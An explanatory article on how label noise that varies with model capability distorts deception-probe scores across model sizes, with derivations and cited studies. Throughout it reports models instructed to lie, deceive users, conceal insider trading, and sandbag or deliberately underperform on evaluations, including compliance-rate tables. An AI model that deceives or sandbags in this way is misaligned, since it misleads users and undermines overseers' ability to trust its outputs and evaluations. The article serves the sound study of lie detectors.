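# Label noise that varies with model capability, and what it does to interpretability comparisons across model sizes

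## How interpretability datasets get their labels

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network while it produces its output. They often use probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and predict some property of what the model is doing, such as whether it is lying. To train and test a probe, researchers need examples labeled with the right answer. They often create these by instructing the model to behave in a certain way and then treating the instruction as the correct label.

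A researcher asks a small language model and a large one, the *subject models* of the experiment, 200 trivia questions each. The prompt tells the model to answer falsely on 100 questions and truthfully on the other 100. The researcher records each model's internal state as it answers and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe scores 0.74 on the small model and 0.89 on the large one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This looks like evidence that lying leaves a clearer trace inside larger models.

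The researcher then reads the answers and finds that both models told the truth whenever the prompt asked for it. But on the other 100 questions, the large model gave 98 false answers and the small model only 60. The dataset therefore labels 40 of the small model's true answers as lies, and the probe's score drops when it doesn't flag them. A probe that separated false answers from true ones equally well in both models, at 0.90, could produce exactly these two scores.

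### Activations, probes and scores

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called *activations*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if there were only two activations per token and the weights were 0.8 and −0.4, a token with activations (1.0, 0.5) would score 0.6 and a token with activations (3.0, 0.5) would score 2.2. Any cut-off between those scores would separate the two tokens. Training finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. To score a whole answer, researchers often average over its tokens.

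Probes are appealing largely because they are inexpensive to run, since the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks about as well as a prompted language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures of probe quality that recur in this literature. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in four of the six pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.67.

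Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Unlike AUROC, it needs a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.3, the probe catches all three lies and passes one of the two honest answers, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. With the cut-off at 0.5, it catches only two of the lies, and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.58. Averaging the two shares also keeps a useless detector from scoring well on an imbalanced dataset. With 10 lies and 90 honest answers, a detector that never flags an answer as a lie is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

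Both measures take the labels as given. Nothing in either calculation can distinguish an error by the probe from an error in the label.

### Three kinds of label

An *instruction label* records what the prompt told the model to do. A *behaviour label* records what the model did, as checked from its output. A *belief label* records whether the model asserted something it held to be false. The three labels can differ even on a single question, such as what the capital of Australia is, where the correct answer is Canberra and a common wrong answer is Sydney.

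| Prompt asks for | Model holds true | Model answers | Instruction label | Behaviour label | Belief label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a lie | Canberra | Sydney | lie | false | lie |
| a lie | Canberra | Canberra | lie | true | honest |
| a lie | Sydney | Canberra | lie | true | lie |
| a lie | Sydney | Sydney | lie | false | honest |
| the truth | Sydney | Sydney | honest | false | honest |
| the truth | Canberra | Melbourne, by a slip | honest | false | honest |

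If a model told to lie about Australia's capital ignores the instruction and says "Canberra", anyone with an answer key can catch the labelling error. The error is harder to catch when the model ignores the instruction but wrongly believes the capital is Sydney. It then says "Sydney" in good faith, yet the instruction label and the behaviour label both mark the answer as a lie. Conversely, a model with the same false belief that tries to deceive may give the correct answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) openly accept that a "knowing falsehood", as they define it, can be objectively true.

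*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true, and divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models and found that factual accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). False answers from a weak model are thus more likely to be mistakes than those from a strong one, so a behaviour label that covers both mistakes and lies means something different in a small model than in a large one.

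Belief labels avoid this, but they have to be inferred, because a transcript doesn't directly show what a model believes. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure to lie, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and record "no belief" when the answers are missing or inconsistent. Another language model extracts the claims from the answers, and a program compares them. On 150 examples the team labelled by hand, the automatic label matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

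Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a software tool;
- the model reliably says it once the researcher removes the incentive to say otherwise;
- the model has learned a body of training text too well to have missed it.

All of these methods assume that a belief the model holds in one setting carries over to another, and that assumption can fail. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere error, and a dataset that labels it a lie is wrong.

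### The instruction pair

Much of the training data for deception probes is labeled by the instruction the model was given, which takes no extra effort. This practice goes back at least to *Representation Engineering*, which paired true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest about them and found a direction in the model's activations that identified the instruction on new examples more than 90% of the time. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) developed the practice into the design that later work copies. They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

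Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, start with a true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and make two copies. One follows a prompt that begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other follows the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They feed the statement to the model as though the model had written it, record the activations over the statement, and drop the last five tokens, so that the text ends before it is clear whether the claim will be true or false. A logistic regression then learns to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

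The cut at the end keeps the probe from learning to recognise true statements instead. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt the design with 306 true facts in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They also hide the prompt's tokens from the probe, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the label. In their example about Pluto, the probe sees 7 of the 56 tokens. Those seven are identical in both copies, so any difference in activations must come from the earlier prompt.

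This design is popular because it needs no judge or answer key and works the same way for any model. But the statement is *off-policy* text, written elsewhere and fed to the model, as opposed to *on-policy* text, which the subject model produces itself. The label therefore records the prompt accurately but does not show whether the model would have lied if left to finish the sentence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula in which "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" coincide only as often as the model does what each instruction asks.

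The wording of the instruction also affects probe performance more than any other factor tested. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a 9-billion-parameter model, varying the prompts, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other single factor accounted for more than 3%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on more realistic material, in which the model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation, or plays a character with a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They also set a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at that cut-off.

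Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-implemented the method and could reproduce that second result only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the described procedure. The described procedure averages the token scores within each response and sets the cut-off so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code pooled the tokens of all responses and took the 99th percentile, which gives long responses more weight. With the calibration corrected, the detection rate on the roleplaying data fell from 96% to 73.2%. This implies that the original cut-off had a false-alarm rate above 1%.

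*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a separate replication with a detection rate of 86.7% on the same data and at the same nominal false-alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.963. The ranking of responses therefore looks reliable, but the detection rate does not. When models of different sizes are compared on a measure that uses a cut-off, such as balanced accuracy, some of the difference between them is likely to come from where the cut-off fell.

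### Label noise and the question of scale

*Label noise* is the share of labels that are wrong about the property a researcher wants to measure. Whether a label counts as noisy therefore depends on that property. For example, an instruction label, which records whether the prompt told the model to lie, can be correct about the prompt but a poor measure of whether the model lied. Statisticians distinguish two patterns of noise (e.g. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026). Under class-dependent noise, each class has a fixed error rate. Under instance-dependent noise, the rate varies between examples, as when a blurry X-ray is easier to misread than a sharp one. A weak model that manages to lie on easy questions but gets confused on hard ones produces instance-dependent noise. In the extreme case, a model answers half of all questions falsely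 whatever the prompt asks for, and the instruction label carries no information about its behaviour.

Checking the output reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used both methods on one subject model, labelling instructed lies by the prompt and uninstructed ones by a language-model judge. Probes trained and tested on the instructed set reached a balanced accuracy of 1.000, against 0.934 on the uninstructed set. Several factors other than a difference between the two kinds of lie could explain this gap. A human rater agreed with the judge on only 82 to 85% of a sample of 120 responses, so the judge's errors may account for some of the lower accuracy. The prompt fully determines the labels in the instructed set, so a probe can score perfectly there by detecting the prompt. The scenarios also differed between the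 sets, and the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed.

A *confound* is a second factor that changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result on its own. In comparisons across model sizes, an obvious candidate is how often a model obeys the instruction to lie. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), for example, a classifier marked 66.5% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as deceptive and 79.2% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, and probe accuracy also rose with size. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four scored higher on more capable models. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is good evidence that the model knew the answer but no evidence that it lied when told to. They caution that some of their lie labels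 may be wrong, so even a perfect detector might score below 100%.

A probe's score may therefore rise with model size because larger models represent lying more distinctly or because their labels are more accurate. Both explanations can fit the scores of the models tested so far and still predict different scores for later ones. If larger models do represent lying more distinctly, there is some reason to expect probes to keep improving on the next generation. If better labels account for the rise, the improvement will stop once models follow nearly every instruction, and the probes on small models were better than their scores suggested.

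Labels need not improve with capability. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the prompts in a well-known honesty benchmark resembled real use, and the larger, newer models generally rated most of them as unrealistic. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may still follow its instructions perfectly. The instruction and behaviour labels then agree, but the belief label is more doubtful than it was for a weaker model that was more likely to treat the scenario as real.

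The answer matters to developers who rely on probes. Work by Kramár and colleagues has already informed the probes Google uses to screen for cyber-attack requests in the public versions of Gemini. A company that wants to use a similar probe to detect lying in a future model must decide how far to rely on it before that model exists, by extrapolating from scores on present models. Nobody instructs the model to lie in deployment, so any part of the trend in scores that came from models obeying such instructions better won't carry over.

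## How label errors change a measured score

In the trivia example, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 scored lower on the small model than on the large one because the small model less often obeyed the instruction to lie. The same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that researchers produce by instruction.

Two rates describe how well the instruction label matches the behaviour. The *compliance rate*, c1, is the share of answers given under an instruction to lie that are lies. The *spontaneous rate*, c0, is the share of answers given without that instruction that are lies. The *compliance difference*, g = c1 − c0, equals 1 when the label always matches the behaviour and 0 when the model lies equally often with or without the instruction. In the trivia example, c0 was 0 for both models, and c1 was 0.60 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one.

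The derivation also assumes that, given whether an answer is a lie, the probe's score is independent of the instruction. An honest answer from a model that ignored an instruction to lie then scores like any other honest answer. Statisticians call such label errors *non-differential*.

### AUROC

AUROC compares random pairs of a positive and a negative example. With instruction labels, the positive is an answer the model gave when told to lie, and the negative is an answer it gave without that instruction. Let A be the true AUROC, which the probe would get if every label matched what the model did. A random pair falls into one of four cases.

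| Instructed answer | Uninstructed answer | How often | Chance that the instructed answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie | honest | c1 × (1 − c0) | A |
| honest | lie | (1 − c1) × c0 | 1 − A |
| lie | lie | c1 × c0 | 0.5 |
| honest | honest | (1 − c1) × (1 − c0) | 0.5 |

The measured AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the third. Every row contributes 0.5 times its frequency, and those contributions add up to 0.5. The first row adds an extra A − 0.5 each time it occurs, and the second row takes the same amount away. The first row's frequency minus the second's is c1 − c1c0 − c0 + c1c0, which is just c1 − c0. So:

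measured AUROC = 0.5 + g × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Label errors shrink the probe's lead over guessing to g times its true size. In the trivia example, the measured score is 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.74 for the small model and 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.89 for the large one.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon et al., 2015) proves this result for any scoring rule. If a share α of the examples labeled positive are really negative, and a share β of those labeled negative are really positive, then corrupted AUROC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUROC + (α + β)/2. Substituting α = 1 − c1 and β = c0 gives the equation above. Menon et al. credit Blum and Mitchell (1998) with an earlier version for balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy.

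Angluin and Laird proposed an earlier, related model in 1988, in which every label flips with the same probability η. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that under this model, a classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. With 20% noise, a classifier with a 10% error rate appears to have a 26% error rate. In balanced data, such flips give c1 = 1 − η and c0 = η, so g = 1 − 2η and the shrinkage is the same.

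### Balanced accuracy and its ceiling

Suppose that, at some cut-off, a probe flags a share t of the lies and a share f of the honest answers. Its true balanced accuracy is 0.5 + (t − f)/2. Among the instructed answers it flags c1t + (1 − c1)f, and among the others c0t + (1 − c0)f. The difference between those two shares is g(t − f), so balanced accuracy obeys the same formula as AUROC:

measured balanced accuracy = 0.5 + g × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5)

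A perfect lie detector has a true balanced accuracy of 1, so it scores (1 + g)/2 on instruction labels. That is also how often instruction and behaviour labels agree in a balanced dataset. Half the answers come from instructions to lie and match their label at rate c1. The other half match at rate 1 − c0, and these rates average to (1 + g)/2.

Researchers can use this ceiling to check whether a probe responds only to lying. If a model's behavior matches its labels in 79% of cases, such a probe cannot score above 0.79, except by luck in a small sample. A probe that scores 0.90 on those labels must be picking up something else that correlates with them, most likely the instruction itself.

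### Three models with the same true score

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.95 on each of three models, with 2, 8 and 80 billion parameters. All three lie spontaneously 2% of the time, and they differ only in how often they lie when told to.

| Parameters | c1 | g | True AUROC | Measured AUROC | Measured 1 − AUROC | Score of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.761 | 0.239 | 0.79 |
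| 8 billion | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.851 | 0.149 | 0.89 |
| 80 billion | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.98 |

The measured AUROC climbs from 0.76 to 0.93 although nothing about the probe or the models' representation of lying has changed.

The column for 1 − AUROC could be mistaken for a scaling law, a regular mathematical relation between model size and performance. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) plot this quantity, which they call probe error, because AUROC flattens out as it nears 1 and can hide steady progress. If probe error falls as a power of model size, the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In one task, telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The fitted exponent was 0.22, so each doubling in size multiplied the error by 0.86.

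The invented numbers fit such a line even better. Between 2 and 8 billion parameters the error falls by a factor of 1.60, and between 8 and 80 billion by a factor of 2.19. Both steps correspond to an exponent of 0.34. Each doubling multiplies the error by 0.79, the same figure that Wu and Wei report for Google's Gemma-4 models. The example's sizes make the fit exact by design, but the effect doesn't depend on them. With sizes of 2, 16 and 128 billion, a straight line would still account for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the error. (Wu and Wei's own trend needs a different explanation, since their labels come from the text and are identical for every model.)

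Extrapolation would expose the mistake. The fitted line predicts an error of 0.031 at 800 billion parameters. If the true AUROC stays at 0.95, though, the measured error can't fall below 0.05 however obedient the model becomes. Rearranging the formula shows why:

measured error = (1 − g)/2 + g × true error

The first term comes entirely from the labels. It is 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.02 for the largest, so better compliance can supply little further improvement beyond the largest model. A researcher who has only these three models can't see that from the plot.

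When labels are equally noisy at every model size, the same equation applies, but its first term is constant. This constant flattens the line of a true power law for larger models, which may partly explain why Wu and Wei found their loosest fit on a content-moderation task. They suspect the labels for that task are noisier because they combine human votes, listed categories and language model outputs.

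### Detection rates with a separate cut-off

Some researchers, like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, report the share of lies a probe catches at a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary chat responses. Suppose the chat data contain no lies, and honest answers in the test score like ordinary chat. The measured detection rate is then:

c1 × true detection rate + (1 − c1) × 0.01

The spontaneous rate no longer affects the detection rate, because the uninstructed test answers aren't used. The detection rate also no longer has a floor at 0.5. Of the honest answers mislabeled as lies, 99% count as misses, so the detection rate is nearly proportional to compliance.

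If the scores of lies and of honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 puts their centres 2.33 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flags 1% of honest answers is also 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the honest curve. This puts it at the centre of the curve for lies, so the probe catches half of them. Measured against instruction labels, the probe appears to catch 30% of lies in the smallest model, 40% in the middle one and 49% in the largest. A probe that caught every lie would appear to catch 60%, 80% and 98%.

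If the researcher instead set the cut-off on the uninstructed test answers, the share of lies caught would again depend on the spontaneous rate, and the effect is surprisingly large. Only 2% of those answers are lies, but they are concentrated at the top of the ranking, where the cut-off has to go. To flag 1% of the whole group, the researcher must raise the cut-off until it flags only 0.3% of honest answers, and the probe then catches only 34% of lies, down from 50%. This is a good reason to prefer separate data, provided that they resemble the honest answers in the test.

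### Errors in test labels and in training labels

Researchers use labels both to train a probe and to test it, and everything so far concerns the test. Collecting more test answers reduces the uncertainty in the measured score but doesn't remove the shrinkage. With a million answers from the 2-billion-parameter model, the probe would still score 0.761. Only better labels or a correction that uses an estimate of g can change that.

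Label errors harm training less than they harm measured scores. As long as g is above zero, measured AUROC rises linearly with true AUROC, so the scoring rule that ranks answers best by the instruction labels also ranks them best by behaviour. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits the 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues as the first to show this for both AUROC and balanced error. With enough noisy examples, a suitable training method can in principle find the same ranking as it would with clean ones.

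Noise does raise the number of examples needed. Let m1 be the average of an activation, or of any weighted sum of activations, over lies, and let m0 be its average over honest answers. The instructed group contains both, so its average is c1m1 + (1 − c1)m0. The other group's average is c0m1 + (1 − c0)m0. The two averages differ by g(m1 − m0), so the difference the probe has to learn from is g times what it would be with correct labels.

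Label errors multiply the expected difference between the two groups' averages by g, which is less than 1, but they don't reduce the random variation between examples. With n examples in each group and a spread of s within each, the difference has a sampling error of about s√(2/n), so the ratio of signal to sampling error is proportional to g√n. Matching the ratio that clean labels would give takes 1/g² times as many labels, which is 3.0 times as many for the smallest of the three models, 1.6 times for the middle one and 1.1 times for the largest.

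The calculation is approximate because a mixture of lies and honest answers is more spread out than either alone. The extra spread is only along the direction that separates the two. Mixing doesn't change the spread along a model's thousands of other directions, where chance differences can skew a probe.

Formal results agree with this. In Diochnos's proof of Angluin and Laird's theorem, label noise multiplies the gap between a good classifier and a bad one by 1 − 2η, and telling them apart takes a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) covers error rates that differ between the classes. In its bound for AUROC, the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/g. Estimation error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting this growth again takes 1/g² times as many labels.

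It is less clear whether every method needs that many labels. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) proved that, for any learning algorithm, symmetric noise reduces the effective number of examples to at most 1 − 2η times the actual number, which corresponds to needing at least 1/g times as many labels. Their upper bound on the error grows roughly as 1/g when noise is heavy, which corresponds to 1/g² times as many labels. They don't know which of the two bounds is loose.

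In a comparison across model sizes, label errors in the training data weaken the probes, and errors in the test data distort their scores. If every model supplies 1,000 training answers, those from the smallest model are about as useful as 340 clean ones, and those from the largest about as useful as 920. The small model's probe may therefore actually be worse, and its noisy test labels make it look even worse than it is.

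The effect of label errors also depends on the training method. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) traces the study of label noise to a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch, who found that linear discriminant analysis is robust to random label flips when the two classes are equally common. This method draws a straight boundary using the average and spread of each class. Cannings and colleagues showed that its robustness in this case is an exception. In their simulation, one class made up 90% of the data and 30% of the training labels were wrong. As the data grew, nearest neighbours and support vector machines approached the lowest possible error rate of 7%, but discriminant analysis stayed above it.

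In that simulation, both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, so random label flips shift the boundary without changing its direction. A probe trained this way would keep its AUROC but lose accuracy at its cut-off. Logistic regression, the usual choice for deception probes, has no general guarantee either. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a result by Long and Servedio (2008) that even symmetric noise can reduce a linear classifier to random guessing when it is trained with any of a family of objectives that includes the logistic one. Long and Servedio built their data to produce this failure, so their result describes a worst case and does not predict how a typical probe will perform.

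### When errors fall on hard questions

The formulas depend on the honest answers that the labels mark as lies. To isolate them, set c0 to zero and keep c1 at 0.60 and the true AUROC at 0.95. In 60% of pairs the probe compares a lie with an honest answer, which contributes 0.57 to the measured score. In the other 40% it compares two honest answers, one of them from a model that ignored the instruction to lie. Let h be the chance that this answer scores higher. Then:

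measured AUROC = 0.57 + 0.4 × h

When the noise is non-differential, h is 0.5 and the measured score is 0.77. The score rises to 0.85 if h is 0.7 and falls to 0.69 if h is 0.3.

h could plausibly be above or below 0.5. A weak model may fail to lie mainly on hard questions, where the probe may rate its honest answers closer to lies than its honest answers to easy questions. That pushes h above 0.5, and the measured score falls by less than the formula predicts. Alternatively, the model may fail to lie mainly about facts it knows so well that it gives the true answer anyway. The probe may rate those answers as especially honest, and the measured score then falls by more than the formula predicts. The compliance rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

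Errors on hard items also weaken the assurance about training. In their 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues let the chance of a wrong label vary from item to item. The best ranking by noisy labels is then not always the best by true labels. They proved that the best ranking stays the same if errors are most common on the most ambiguous items and the error rate for positives minus the error rate for negatives never increases as items become more clearly positive. Even then, noisy and clean AUROC are no longer linearly related, and only a bound connects them. Balanced accuracy is no longer protected either, because its best cut-off depends on each item's own error rate.

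Their proofs also require every item's label to carry some information, which instruction labels may not do. If a weak model lies no more often when told to lie than when not told to on some questions, g is zero for those questions, and no amount of data from them will help.

Menon and colleagues tested the effect of such noise on scans of handwritten digits. They kept only the zeros and nines that a straight boundary could separate cleanly, flipped training labels most often near that boundary, and tested on correct labels. A standard linear method classified 98.5% of test digits correctly with 12% of training labels flipped, 89.9% with 27% flipped, and 74.1% with 38% flipped. A method designed for this kind of noise reached 92.4% and 78.6% at the two higher levels. The training noise thus lowered accuracy substantially at realistic sample sizes, even though the data were chosen to suit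 a linear classifier.

### When errors follow the probe's score

Medicine and remote sensing have long dealt with imperfect reference labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that label errors independent of a classifier's own errors usually make it look worse than it is, whereas label errors that strongly tend to fall on the same cases as the classifier's can make it look better. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test appears to catch 80% of cases when its errors are independent of the reference test's, and 96% when the two tests' errors among patients with the disease have a correlation of 0.4.

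Foody's most extreme simulation tests a classifier that performs at chance against reference labels with 30% errors, all on cases the classifier also gets wrong. On balanced data, the classifier's balanced accuracy then appears to be 0.80 instead of its true value of 0.50. Something similar could happen if a language-model judge supplied the labels and was misled by the same superficial cues as the probe.

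With instruction labels, one version of this problem occurs when the probe responds to the instruction itself. This can happen when the behaviour and the instruction always agree in the training data, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls "perfect aliasing". An honest answer under an instruction to lie then scores like a lie. In the example above, h rises to 0.95 and the measured AUROC returns to 0.95, so the label errors no longer show in the score.

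### When errors differ by class

Instruction labels are usually wrong much more often in one direction than in the other. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 40% of the instructed answers have the wrong label, compared with 2% of the other answers. The formulas for AUROC and balanced accuracy allow for this difference because c1 and c0 can take any values, but most other measures don't allow for it. Menon and colleagues (2015) gave strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only common classification measure that researchers can optimise on noisy labels without knowing the error rates.

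To maximise accuracy, a probe trained on clean labels should flag an answer as a lie when it outputs a probability above 0.5. Suppose the probe is trained on instruction labels instead, and half the prompts ask for a lie. In the smallest model, 3% of actual lies are labelled "honest" and 29% of honest answers are labelled "lie". Menon and colleagues' formula then gives a corrected cut-off of (1 − 0.03 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.63. The cut-off is 0.57 for the middle model and 0.50 for the largest. A researcher who uses 0.5 throughout will flag too many honest answers in the two smaller models and about the right number in the largest, which is another reason accuracy will seem to improve with size.

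Unequal class sizes cause a related problem when the labels come from a judge with a fixed error rate. Suppose the judge mislabels 10% of lies and 10% of honest answers. If half of all answers are lies, g is 0.80. If only a tenth are lies, the judge labels equal numbers of lies and honest answers as lies, so c1 is 0.50 and g falls to 0.49. Foody simulated this case with a classifier that gets 80% of each class right. The share of negatives it appeared to classify correctly fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but by the same arithmetic the share for positives drops from 0.80 to 0.50. If larger models lie more or less often than smaller ones, a judge that is equally accurate on all of them will shrink their scores by different amounts.

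## How often models do what their labels say

The last section's example assumed that three models lied 60%, 80% and 98% of the time when told to. Measured compliance rates vary even more widely and follow model size much less closely.

### Compliance on questions the model can answer

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told several large models to deceive the user, then gave them 200 trivia questions, 200 translation tasks and 200 maths problems. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the same model had answered correctly without the instruction. This rule excludes questions the model can't answer, so the spontaneous rate is zero by construction and the share of deceptive answers is c1.

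*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on 2,000 physics, law, psychology and economics questions from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test with ten options per question. One prompt asked for an ordinary answer. Another told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model, a behaviour known as sandbagging. For each field, Cacioli reports the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong under the second prompt. This is the same measure of compliance, and the table pools it over the four fields.

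| Model | Told to | Questions it could answer | Share it then got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | underperform | about 840 | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | underperform | about 910 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | underperform | about 800 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | deceive | up to 600 | 98% / 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | deceive | up to 600 | 80% / 94% |
| GPT-4o | deceive | up to 600 | 53% / 42% |
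| o1 | deceive | up to 600 | 71% / refused |

If a row has two results, the first is with the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the second is with it in the user's message.

Compliance was 51% in the Llama row at 8 billion parameters and 98% in the one at 70 billion, but the instructions, the questions and the model generations also differ between those rows, so the increase can't be attributed to size alone. Size also can't explain other large gaps in the table. Llama-3-8B complied about four times as often as Qwen-2.5-7B, and GPT-4o about half as often as Llama 3.3 70B.

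A model that complies at first may not keep complying. When a model had answered deceptively, Vaugrante and colleagues gave it an unrelated task and then asked a follow-up question about the original item. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro deceived again only 7 to 8% of the time, compared with 91% for o1. A researcher who labelled whole conversations by their opening instruction would label nearly all of Llama's first answers correctly but mislabel nearly all of its second answers.

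### Underperforming by position

Cacioli borrowed the design of the small-model experiment from psychologists who test whether patients are faking an impairment. On a multiple-choice test, a person who doesn't know the answers should score at chance. A score well below chance suggests the person recognises the correct answers and avoids them. With ten options, chance is 10%. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below that in any field, and the lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama-3-8B in law.

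Qwen and Phi largely did not follow the instruction. Depending on the field, 61 to 89% of their answers were the same as under the ordinary prompt. Llama's answers changed much more, but they shifted toward the middle of the list. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. In physics, its accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points on questions whose correct answer was A and rose by 32.7 points on those whose correct answer was E.

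In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli tested whether the wrong answers at E and F were just unusually attractive by rotating the options so that every position held different content. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the rotated options, it was right on 72.1% of questions whose correct answer was at E and 4.3% of those whose correct answer was at A. The preference held only in aggregate, since Llama kept the same letter on just 37.3% of individual questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed positional rule.

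If the behaviour of interest is giving a wrong answer, then in the formulas c1 is 1 minus the accuracy under the instruction and c0 is 1 minus the ordinary accuracy, so g is the drop in accuracy. In the second experiment, with the options in their original order, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% for Llama (g = 0.16), from 43.0% to 40.5% for Phi (g = 0.03) and from 45.1% to 43.8% for Qwen (g = 0.01). A detector that recognised every wrong answer would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.58 on Llama's instruction labels and 0.51 on Qwen's.

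A different instruction lowered accuracy far more in two of the models. For about a third of the questions in the first experiment, Cacioli also asked for the option the model believed was *least likely* to be correct. Qwen's accuracy in economics fell from 54.6% under the ordinary prompt to 2.4%, and Phi's in psychology fell from 62.6% to 3.0%. Both models could therefore avoid correct answers but didn't do so when told to underperform. In economics, the new wording raised Qwen's g from zero to 0.52. Llama, the only one of the three to respond much to "underperform", stayed above chance in every field when asked for the least likely answer.

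More precise instructions don't always make models do what they're told. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli compared six ways of asking Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to do badly. One told the model to work out the most likely correct answer and then choose something else. Under this instruction, the two models chose option I for 99.9% and 87.4% of questions, and they also chose I every time when the prompt contained no question. Their accuracy was 9.9% and 12.8%, the lowest under any of the six instructions, so this prompt was the most successful by a count of wrong answers. Instruction and behaviour labels agreed on about nine in ten of the answers. But the models had almost stopped responding to the questions and weren't deliberately avoiding correct answers, and checking any single answer wouldn't reveal this.

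All three experiments used compressed copies of the models, and the results above come from runs that always took the most probable next token. Either of these may have exaggerated the models' tendency to choose one letter, although Llama still chose E and F most often when Cacioli repeated part of the second experiment with random sampling.

### Why the errors are structured

The formulas for measured scores assume that the probe treats a mislabelled answer like any other answer of its true kind. The small models' errors give two reasons to doubt this.

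When told to underperform, Llama failed mostly in subjects it knew well. Of the questions it could answer, it got 66% wrong in physics and 70% in law, but only 35% in psychology, its best field. Qwen and Phi also complied least in psychology and economics, where they were most accurate. Cacioli found the same pattern across individual questions. Each Llama model gave the same letter for at least half of its answers, but was still more likely to be right on easy questions than on hard ones. The wrongly labelled answers are therefore disproportionately correct answers given with confidence, which would tend to push the measured score below the formula's prediction.

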